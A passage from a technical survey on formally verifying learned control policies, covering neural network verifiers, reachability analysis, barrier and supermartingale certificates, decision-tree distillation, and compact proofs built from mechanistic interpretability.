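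NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. In practice, NP-hardness means engineers can't be sure in advance how long a proof will take. In one test described by Ladner and colleagues, a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provable. It ran out of time on about 1% of the questions for the easiest network and 14% for the hardest.

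A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive over the allowed range of inputs matters more. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change, so most of its ReLUs can't switch state. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to be harder to verify without changing their outputs, so two policies with identical behaviour can differ in how easy they are to prove safe. Decision trees are often easier to verify than networks.

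### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a constraint solver that delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases as long as possible. These checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the same networks.

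In the competition's main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splitting produced only 544 proofs, although it also ran without a GPU.

Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for the winner, none for the runner-up and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also model the policy in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the policy rounds its results, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the model may fail on the real machine.

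### From one decision to a whole flight

To check a whole flight, a verifier starts with the set of states in which the drone might begin. It uses the environment model to compute a set that contains every state the drone could be in one step later, then repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, no flight from those starting states can crash within the steps checked.

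Computing the exact sets is usually impractical, and for some systems impossible, so verifiers compute sets that are slightly too large. The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a drone is x metres from the point where it should hover, and each second its policy corrects half of the error. A drone that starts within 1 metre will be within a millimetre after ten seconds. But if the analysis bounds the position and the correction separately, x is between −1 and 1 and the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the bounds on the next position are −1.5 and 1.5. These bounds grow by half every second, and after ten seconds they allow the drone to be more than 57 metres away.

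Verifiers reduce this growth by tracking how the correction depends on the position, or by analysing several steps together, which takes more computation. They can also work backwards from unsafe states. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute forward sets for most of the period, then find the states that could lead to an unsafe state in the remaining steps. If the last of these forward sets contains none of those states, and no earlier forward set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. The backward calculation resembles a shield's list of dangerous cells, except that it includes only the actions this policy would take.

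They tested this on three systems from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying continuous systems, with controllers of several sizes that they trained themselves:

| System | State variables | Controller | Period covered | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 layers of 50 to 200 neurons | 2 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds | 6 to 9 seconds |
| Car | 4 | 1 layer of 250 to 1,000 neurons | 10 seconds | 19 to 49 minutes | 4 to 7 minutes |
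| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 layers of 32 to 128 neurons | 1 second | 97 to 120 minutes | 58 to 70 minutes |

A forward run also checks that the system reaches its goal. FABRIC needs a second run for that, and for the aircraft the two runs together take longer than forward analysis alone. The proofs cover small sets of starting points. The car's, for example, is a square 0.05 units wide in an area 24 units across.

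*Closing the Loop* combines the controller and the environment model in a single calculation, so the verifier can split either one and track how successive steps depend on each other. It improves on earlier tools but still calls scalability the central obstacle.

### Certificates

A certificate can prove safety over an unlimited time without following the system step by step. Let x′ = f(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x when the policy π picks the action. A barrier function h must satisfy three conditions:

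- h(x) ≥ 0 at every possible starting state.
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0.

The system starts with h at zero or above, and no step can make h negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the hovering drone, x′ = 0.5x, and h = 1 − x² meets the third condition because 1 − 0.25x² is at least zero whenever 1 − x² is. This proves that the drone stays within 1 metre forever, although the crude step-by-step analysis couldn't prove it for even one second. Here the policy's own action has to keep h from going negative, whereas the control barrier functions used in filters require only that some control does so.

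A Lyapunov function V also shows that the system makes progress. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Within the region where V ≤ c, every step from a state other than the target lowers V. A system that starts in this region therefore never leaves it, and is safe if the region contains no unsafe states. If each step outside a small zone around the target lowers V by at least a fixed amount δ, the system reaches the zone within c/δ steps, because V can't fall below zero.

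When the environment is random, a supermartingale function V can limit the probability of failure. V is never negative, it is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and from any safe state its expected value after the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x₀ is then at most V(x₀). This is because, if each run stops when it fails, the average of V over all runs never rises above V(x₀). V is at least 1 on the failed runs and never negative on the others, so the fraction of runs that fail can't exceed V(x₀).

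Suppose a drone moves 1 metre towards a wall with probability 1/4 each second, and 1 metre away with probability 3/4. Let V = (1/3)ᵈ, where d is the drone's distance from the wall in metres, so V is 1 at the wall. A move towards the wall triples V and a move away divides it by three, so the expected next value of V is (1/4)·3V + (3/4)·V/3 = V. A drone that starts 3 metres away therefore has at most a 1 in 27 chance (about 3.7%) of ever hitting the wall.

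For realistic systems, researchers often train a second network as the certificate and check it with a verifier. Since each condition covers at most one step, they can combine the policy, the environment model and the certificate into one network and check it with the same tools they use for a single decision. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, they can train the certificate further on that state and check it again. The 2026 competition included certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, in combined networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. These problems are harder than their size suggests because they cover the whole permitted state space instead of a small neighbourhood of one input.

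Marzari and colleagues warn that learned certificates only move the burden of verification. A policy may still be safe if the search for a certificate fails. A certificate gives a reason why the policy is safe, but when h is a network, a person can understand the three conditions and still may not be able to see why h meets them.

### Policies that see through a camera

When a policy relies on a camera, the environment model must also describe the images the camera could produce. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a small network that generates the image for a given state under varying conditions, such as lighting.

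They studied a simulated car that must stop before it reaches an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, controls the brakes. The researchers divided the combinations of starting distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. For grayscale images produced by a generator from earlier work, their procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Most of the failures would occur under any policy, because the simulated car needs about 57 metres to stop from its top speed even at full braking, and a crash is unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting points.

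The calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours, although the system has only two state variables. For colour images, the procedure settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. Larger image networks take much more computation to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with an image network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with a network of 1.73 million parameters that uses attention, the mechanism that modern language models are based on. The larger network was harder to verify but better for driving, because it estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

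These proofs apply to the images that the drawing network can produce, and nobody has proved that a real camera produces only such images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids modelling images. It assumes that the estimated state is wrong by at most a stated amount and lets an adversary choose the error at every moment. The image network can then remain a black box, but someone has to justify the limit on its errors, and tests can support that limit only statistically.

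### Repairing a policy that fails

When a policy fails verification, engineers need to know where it fails. Finding every input that leads to a forbidden output is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report that for one small collision-avoidance network, mapping these inputs exactly took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found about 90% of the region they occupy in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

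Blocking the last unsafe action before a failure may be too late to prevent it, and retraining the policy can introduce new faults. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trace the failure back to an earlier step where a different action would have kept the system safe, and change the policy only there. They use an unusual controller that is trained much like a neural network but ends up as a circuit of on-off logic. It divides the state space into cells and takes one fixed action in each, so a verifier can look up the action for any cell, and engineers can change one cell without affecting the others.

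In a cruise-control task, the program was told only what counts as a collision and could use full braking as the alternative action. It repaired all five controllers in an average of 19 seconds each, changing the action in about 13% of the cells, and proved them safe for unlimited time.

In a navigation task, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated drives without a failure, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The controller may have had a real fault too rare to show up in the simulations, or the reachable sets may have been too large and caused a false alarm. In either case, the program took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells to produce a controller that it could prove safe.

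### The distance to large agents

The systems in these closed-loop studies have few state variables, and the largest network among them has 1.73 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 100,000 times as many as that network and 13 million times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks. Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap, because in the worst case the computation needed for a proof grows exponentially with the size of the network.

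Large agents also differ in structure. Language models are transformers, and Marzari and colleagues point out that attention doesn't fit the straight-line pieces many verifiers rely on, and that transformers take histories of varying length as input. The competition's image-classifying transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Agents with an internal memory are also hard to verify, because the verifier must allow for every memory the agent might have. A cautious estimate includes memories no real history could produce, which leads to false alarms.

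Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also makes them hard to trust. Engineers can respond by designing the system so that only a small part needs a proof. In a car, for example, a large network could choose the route while a small, verified one controls the brakes, but the small network would still need reliable information about where the obstacles are.

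## Are interpretable policies easier to prove safe?

Interpretable policies, which have a readable form such as a small decision tree or a short program, are often easier to verify than neural networks. This is because their structure is simple, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading them. The advantage is much greater for proofs about single decisions than for proofs about whole runs. Since verifiers can't yet handle large networks, engineers can try replacing the network with an interpretable policy and proving the replacement safe.

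### Copying a network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and used it as a teacher. Their method, VIPER, has five steps:

1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning until it performs well.
2. Let the latest tree act in the environment and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts.
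3. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this data, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set and go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the best tree.

Training uses states from the tree's own flights because the tree's mistakes lead to states the network never visits. A tree trained only on the network's flights would have no examples to follow after its first error.

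The weight of a state s in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the network expects from s, and Q(s, a) is the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the network. Suppose a delivery drone in open air expects a return of 90, and its worst move would lower that to 88. The weight is 2. Beside a building, the worst move causes a crash and a return of −100, so the weight is 190. The second state is then 95 times as likely to enter the training set.

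Counting how often a policy disagrees with its teacher can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which one policy disagrees with the teacher in a single state and earns no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. In the Atari game Pong, their weighted method needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, compared with 7,967 nodes without the weights. But in 2024 experiments on the original Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of the same size performed about equally well with and without the weights.

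### What the first proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues proved a different kind of property for each task:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small disturbances don't change the action, checked at five states | under 2.9 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | The paddle never misses the ball | under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 3 | The pole stays up for 10 steps | 1.5 seconds |

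For comparison, the researchers used Reluplex, an early neural network verifier, to check the Pong property on a network. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and did not finish within an hour on the fifth. The network was trained separately for this test, and verifiers have improved a great deal since, so these times don't show how large the gap is today.

The proof for simplified Pong failed at first. The tree had a perfect score in testing, but the verifier found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Having a readable policy helped here, because the researchers could find a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and see what to change. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the proof then succeeded. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked.

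The cart-pole proof is limited to 10 steps, a fifth of a second in the standard simulator, and to a linear approximation of the true physics.

### Policies written as programs

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a network to guide a search for a short program. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits the program's form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-then rules that switch between standard feedback controllers, which correct an error according to its present size, recent total and rate of change. They searched for the program that best imitated the network on a growing set of situations, including ones the program itself had got into.

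One resulting program controlled acceleration with a single if-then rule and two of the car's 29 sensors. Together with a steering program, it lapped the easier track in about 62 seconds, compared with 54 for the network, and the harder track in 159 seconds, compared with 110. But the programs steered more smoothly and completed four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four.

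Verma and colleagues proved that if the last few readings of engine speed are nearly constant, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but these weren't useful because the simulator already enforces tighter ones. Both results concern the program's outputs and don't imply that the car stays on the track.

### Why single decisions are easy to check

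A decision tree that tests one input at a time divides the possible inputs into boxes and assigns one action to each. Suppose a robot must never drive forward when an obstacle is less than 5 metres away. A verifier goes through the boxes labelled *forward* and checks whether any includes a distance below 5 metres. With a million boxes, this takes a million simple comparisons. A neural network has no such list of boxes, so checking it can take much longer.

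*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) turns this difference into a formal measure. For a given question, it calls one class of models more interpretable than another if answering the question takes less computation for the first class. The models it studies take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. In the table below, "fast" means the time needed to answer the question grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and "hard" means no fast method is known and most researchers believe none exists.

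| Question about a decision | Tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these facts about the input settle it, whatever the rest? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How many inputs that share these facts get a "yes"? | fast | hard | hard |

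A program can answer the first question for a tree by checking each endpoint with the opposite answer, counting the tests on the way there that the input would fail, and taking the lowest count. The second question is a safety check on a single decision. If "obstacle ahead" alone guarantees that the robot won't drive forward, the robot obeys the rule whatever its other inputs are. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found that trees and linear models have the same advantage over networks when the question is how much of an input could change without changing the decision.

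These results partly support the common belief that trees are more interpretable than networks. But whether trees are more interpretable than linear models depends on the question being asked. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and most other definitions depend on human readers.

The speed also depends on the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a network that does the same job. Suppose a drone has 30 warning lights and must turn back when an odd number are on. Any decision tree for this rule must test every light on every path, so it needs 2³⁰ endpoints, about a billion. A network can compute the rule with 30 ReLUs.

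### Why whole runs remain hard

A policy can be simple enough to read in a minute and still fail in ways that readers miss. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to train 21 new decision trees for cart-pole and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps, or 4 seconds. They could not prove any of them safe, and for 20 of the trees they found actual starting positions from which the agent failed within that time.

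Three of these trees scored close to the maximum in ordinary tests, and all three passed the 10-step check from 2018. One had a depth of 3, and so at most eight endpoints, but it still failed from some starting positions. Another failed from 12 of 100 million sampled positions, so a thousand test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault.

As with networks, the verifier follows a set of possible states forward step by step. The tree's tests split this set into pieces that are assigned different actions, and each piece may be split again at the next step. If every piece split in two at each step, there would be 2²⁰⁰ pieces after 200 steps. König and colleagues' verifier discards pieces that lie inside others, but it still often ran out of memory.

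They also used the verifier's failures to improve policies, with a program that traces each failure back to earlier states and retrains the tree partly from there. For another set of cart-pole trees, with a depth of 7, this raised the average proved period from 64 steps to at least 93, although the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. In an easier task with two state variables, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 of 60 without the traced failures.

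Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that the safety of a system controlled by a decision tree is undecidable, even when the system has the simplest kind of dynamics. No program can correctly determine in every case whether such a system is safe. Whether it stays safe for a fixed period can be determined, but in the worst case this is at least as hard as verifying one decision of a neural network.

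### Does readability itself help?

Many policies that people can't read are not hard to verify, which suggests that human understanding isn't what makes a policy easier to prove safe. The verifier in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) is practical for models with few inputs that combine up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20. Models of that size are far too large to read. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends a method for verifying neural network policies to policies made of many trees, using a tool designed for such models. Neither method requires a person to understand how the trees produce their outputs.

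*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the question. The researchers copied expert networks into about 40,000 smaller policies for 16 tasks, using linear formulas, trees that test one input at a time, trees that test combinations of inputs, and small networks. To compare the policies fairly, they translated each one into plain Python with every arithmetic step written out. They measured the time taken to compute one action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the program as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it.

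Trees needed less computation per action than networks, because computing an action uses only one path through the tree, but networks were sometimes more compact. To test verification, the researchers generated 500 random questions per task, each asking whether any state in some range leads to an action in some other range. They timed the cases where the answer was no, since those prove that the policy never takes such an action from those states. Verification time rose roughly exponentially as the policies became larger and slower to compute.

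However, they timed only the networks, because trees need different software, so the times would not be comparable. They criticise the 2018 comparison between trees and Reluplex for the same reason. Their results show that small networks are faster to verify than large ones, but they don't show that trees are faster than networks of equal size. The experiment also had no human readers, so it can't separate the effect of readability from that of size.

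### The proof covers only the tree

A proof about a tree applies to the network it was copied from only if the two always choose the same action. Bastani and colleagues report that their network did not share the fault they found in the simplified Pong tree, but they could not tell whether the network had other faults. Engineers who want to rely on the proof therefore have to either deploy the tree or, if they deploy the network and keep the tree as an explanation, first prove that the two agree, which requires verifying the network.

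An exact conversion avoids this problem. The drone policy from the last section, u = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), equals x when x is below 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so a tree with one test reproduces it exactly. In general, a tree can branch on whether each ReLU is on or off, and anything proved about the tree then holds for the network. The number of branches can double with each ReLU, so the method depends on removing those that no input can reach. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) automates this for controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions, and reports that the conversion can make verification easier in two standard control tasks.

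### The cost in performance

Replacing a network with a tree costs little in simple tasks and a lot in some complex ones. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 endpoints:

| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
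| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree landed the spacecraft better than the network that taught it, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to its training. Larger trees can recover much of the reward lost on the running robot. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the robot reached 96% of its own teacher's reward, but its 9,757 nodes are far too many to read. In their 2025 experiments, Kohler and colleagues found that no form of policy was best everywhere. A small network offered the best balance of simplicity and reward for landing the spacecraft, while a tree was best for Pong. None of the compact policies could solve the Atari game *Seaquest*, which has 180 inputs.

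Ringer and Tokic then shrank their trees, mainly by running each tree, counting how often it used each node, and removing the least-used nodes in batches. If the average reward fell too far, they undid the removal and tried smaller batches. This reduced a cart-pole tree to six endpoints without loss of performance. In a version of the spacecraft task with continuous controls, the reward was about 237 with 1,024 endpoints, 138 with 116 endpoints, and 206 with 32 endpoints, although the results varied widely between episodes.

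Removing rarely used branches may remove one that handles emergencies. The check on average reward catches this only if emergencies are common enough to affect the average, and a fault as rare as the one found in 12 of 100 million starting positions would not affect it. Engineers should verify the tree after pruning. Ringer and Tokic did not verify their trees, and caution that the number of endpoints is only a rough measure of readability.

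### Inputs that mean something

A tree is readable only if its inputs are. A person can make sense of the test "Is the ball above the paddle?" but not of "Is pixel 3,047 brighter than 112?" The Pong trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the screen image, and Verma and colleagues' programs used sensor readings rather than camera images. In a real car, another network would probably have to extract this information from camera images, and a proof about the tree would assume that the network did so correctly.

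Comparisons between inputs can make trees perform better but also make proofs harder. In Kohler and colleagues' 2024 experiments on Atari games, trees that tested one input at a time always performed far worse than the networks. When each node could also compare two inputs, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, trees with 64 nodes matched the networks in six of eight games. They still failed to control the walking robot. People can easily read such comparisons, but the comparisons cut the input space diagonally. The regions are then no longer boxes, so a verifier has to solve a small system of inequalities for each one.

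### Making the shield readable instead

Engineers can avoid the loss of performance by leaving the agent's network as it is and making only its shield readable. Rieder and colleagues compute a conventional shield first, so the guarantee is in place before they explain anything. Besides the decision trees described earlier, they provide a third kind of tree that shows what could happen after a blocked action.

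In the paper's example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The top-level tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The next tree allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that keeping its speed would take the car to position 5, from which it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

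These explanations also depend on meaningful inputs, such as the distance to the nearest hazard. The user can supply these inputs, and the researchers hope to generate them automatically.

A readable shield can help people find errors that a proof can't reveal. The proof assumes that the environment model is correct, but a driver who reads that braking from 5 metres is always enough may know that this is false on ice. The engineers can then correct the model and recompute the shield. The trees don't show why the agent chose to keep its speed, so they don't help people find dangers that the specification leaves out.

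## Can reverse-engineering a trained network produce a proof?

Researchers have turned explanations of very small networks into proofs about their accuracy, and the explanations made the proofs much shorter. A simpler description of a network can shorten a proof to one line, as it did for the drone policy u = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5). Mechanistic interpretability looks for such descriptions by reverse-engineering a trained network into the algorithm it carries out. If large networks also have short descriptions, proofs about them might become practical.

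### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a toy problem. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, b is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

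The researchers use their explanation of the network to design the program, but the proof doesn't assume the explanation is correct. The program allows for the worst possible behaviour of anything the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation leads to a low value of b, perhaps zero, but never to a false guarantee.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and a single attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the ones it attends to. Each increase of one multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 45, the 50 gets nearly 500 times as much weight, so the network outputs 50.

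The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64.

A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head. Take the list 17, 5, 50, 30. The proof considers simpler lists that keep the 50 and the final 30 but contain only one other value, such as 17, 17, 50, 30 and 5, 5, 50, 30. It treats the last number separately because the network produces its answer at that position. The head outputs a weighted average, so the effect of mixing 17 and 5 lies roughly between the effects of using either alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simpler lists, it is also right on the original. The order of the numbers hardly affects the network, so the proof can assume the worst order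 without weakening the result much. The number of combinations to check now grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

Still cheaper proofs avoid going through all combinations of three values. They use the finding that a number's attention score depends almost entirely on its own size, whatever the last number is. The researchers tried 102 strategies, 100 of them of this cheaper kind. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

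| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The refinement in the third row addresses a familiar weakness of bound propagation. A program that minimises two terms separately may assume a different value for the same number in each. If the second term depends mostly on that number, the program can move the second term's average for each value of the number into the first term. The inconsistency then affects only the little that remains in the second term. Researchers can work out where to do this by understanding which parts of the network vary with which inputs.

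Understanding the network saves work here. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With ten numbers per list instead of four, brute force would have to check 69 billion times as many lists, while the estimated length of the cubic proof would grow only about sixfold.

For average accuracy, however, it is hard to prove a bound as tight as the one ordinary testing gives. If testers tried 10,000 random lists and saw eight mistakes, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy was above 99.8%. The cubic proof has no sampling error, but it allows for mistakes on almost one list in twenty. The same proof method could in principle bound the rate of any formally specified failure, but a useful safety guarantee would usually need a much tighter bound.

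### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is that small unexplained errors accumulate. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. When the program calculated an upper limit on the total error using the worst possible combination of remainders, that limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices in full would avoid this but make the proof longer again.

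Suppose a calculation leaves 10,000 unexplained terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01 with no pattern in the signs. They mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1 in magnitude. A proof that can't show they cancel must allow for a sum as large as 100. If each of ten layers loosened the bound by a factor of 100, the final bound would be too loose by a factor of 10²⁰.

The crude analysis of the hovering drone had a similar problem, but verifiers could fix it by tracking how the drone's correction depends on its position. Patternless remainders may have no such relationship to track. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network cancels out. If they are right, better interpretability tools may not be enough to make such proofs short.

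### A proof as a test of an explanation

Compact proofs have also revealed gaps in researchers' explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 pairs to check. The networks' average accuracy was 100%.

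Their proof starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The margin is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. The idealised network's symmetry makes this margin the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever this bound is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right.

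The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of all the networks. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks didn't work the way the explanation described. Some, for example, lacked part of the structure that produces the symmetry.

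Other researchers had already published two explanations of networks like these. Both identified real patterns, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. Researchers usually check an explanation by altering parts of the network and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. That check had not exposed this shortcoming, and Wu and colleagues got similar results from it on a network that the older explanation could not fit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. But a weak bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they converted the explanation into a proof.

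### What a proof about an agent would need

All these networks learned from examples with known answers, and none acted in an environment. In the experiments on finding the largest number, every list was equally likely, and a mistake on one list had no effect on the next. A drone's policy affects which states the drone reaches, so the few inputs on which a proof permits errors could be the ones it meets beside a building. Even if errors were independent, a policy that was right 99.92% of the time would complete a 200-decision flight without a mistake only about 85% of the time.

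An explanation might help more with the search for a certificate. If engineers concluded that a drone always turns back at gaps below a certain width, they could use that width to propose a barrier function. A verifier would then check the function's three conditions. If they held, the proof would be valid even if the engineers had misunderstood the policy.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, now aims for estimates that do not require a full proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

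Reverse-engineering a network would help most with rare failures. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe detector goes off only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure this directly, but only about three million to measure the three conditions separately.

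This estimate is not yet a guarantee, because the three conditions might have a common cause that the analysis missed. If that made them always occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. ARC accepts this kind of risk to avoid the accumulation of worst-case errors. It treats unexplained parts of a network as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

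ARC's most developed method passes statistics through the network instead of individual inputs. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is also close to a bell curve. The method calculates the average and spread of that curve, corrects for correlations and departures from the bell shape, and continues to the next layer.

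ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests mechanistic estimation on simple networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With the computation needed for N samples, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, whereas sampling would usually find no examples of such rare events. It often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware. ARC has since launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on these estimates.

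Networks with random weights have not learned anything, and training creates structure that the method does not track. ARC has made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32. They also worked hard on a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but they could not estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

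ARC's larger conjecture would also apply to agents. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proposes that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's performance, if it is also given information about how training produced the weights. Such a method should be able to estimate, without running any games, how often one chess-playing network would beat another. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. The director also gives less than even odds to one of ARC's main bets, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

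ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, since its purpose is to help a program make an estimate. ARC's approach therefore requires white-box access but not interpretability in the sense used here. Finding explanations of trained networks would probably also require records of training.

### Extracting code and verifying that

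Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose training a network to discover a good algorithm, extracting the algorithm as ordinary code, proving that the code meets a specification, and deploying only the code. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that conventional software could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently. As with a policy copied into a decision tree, the proof would cover the extracted code and not the original network.

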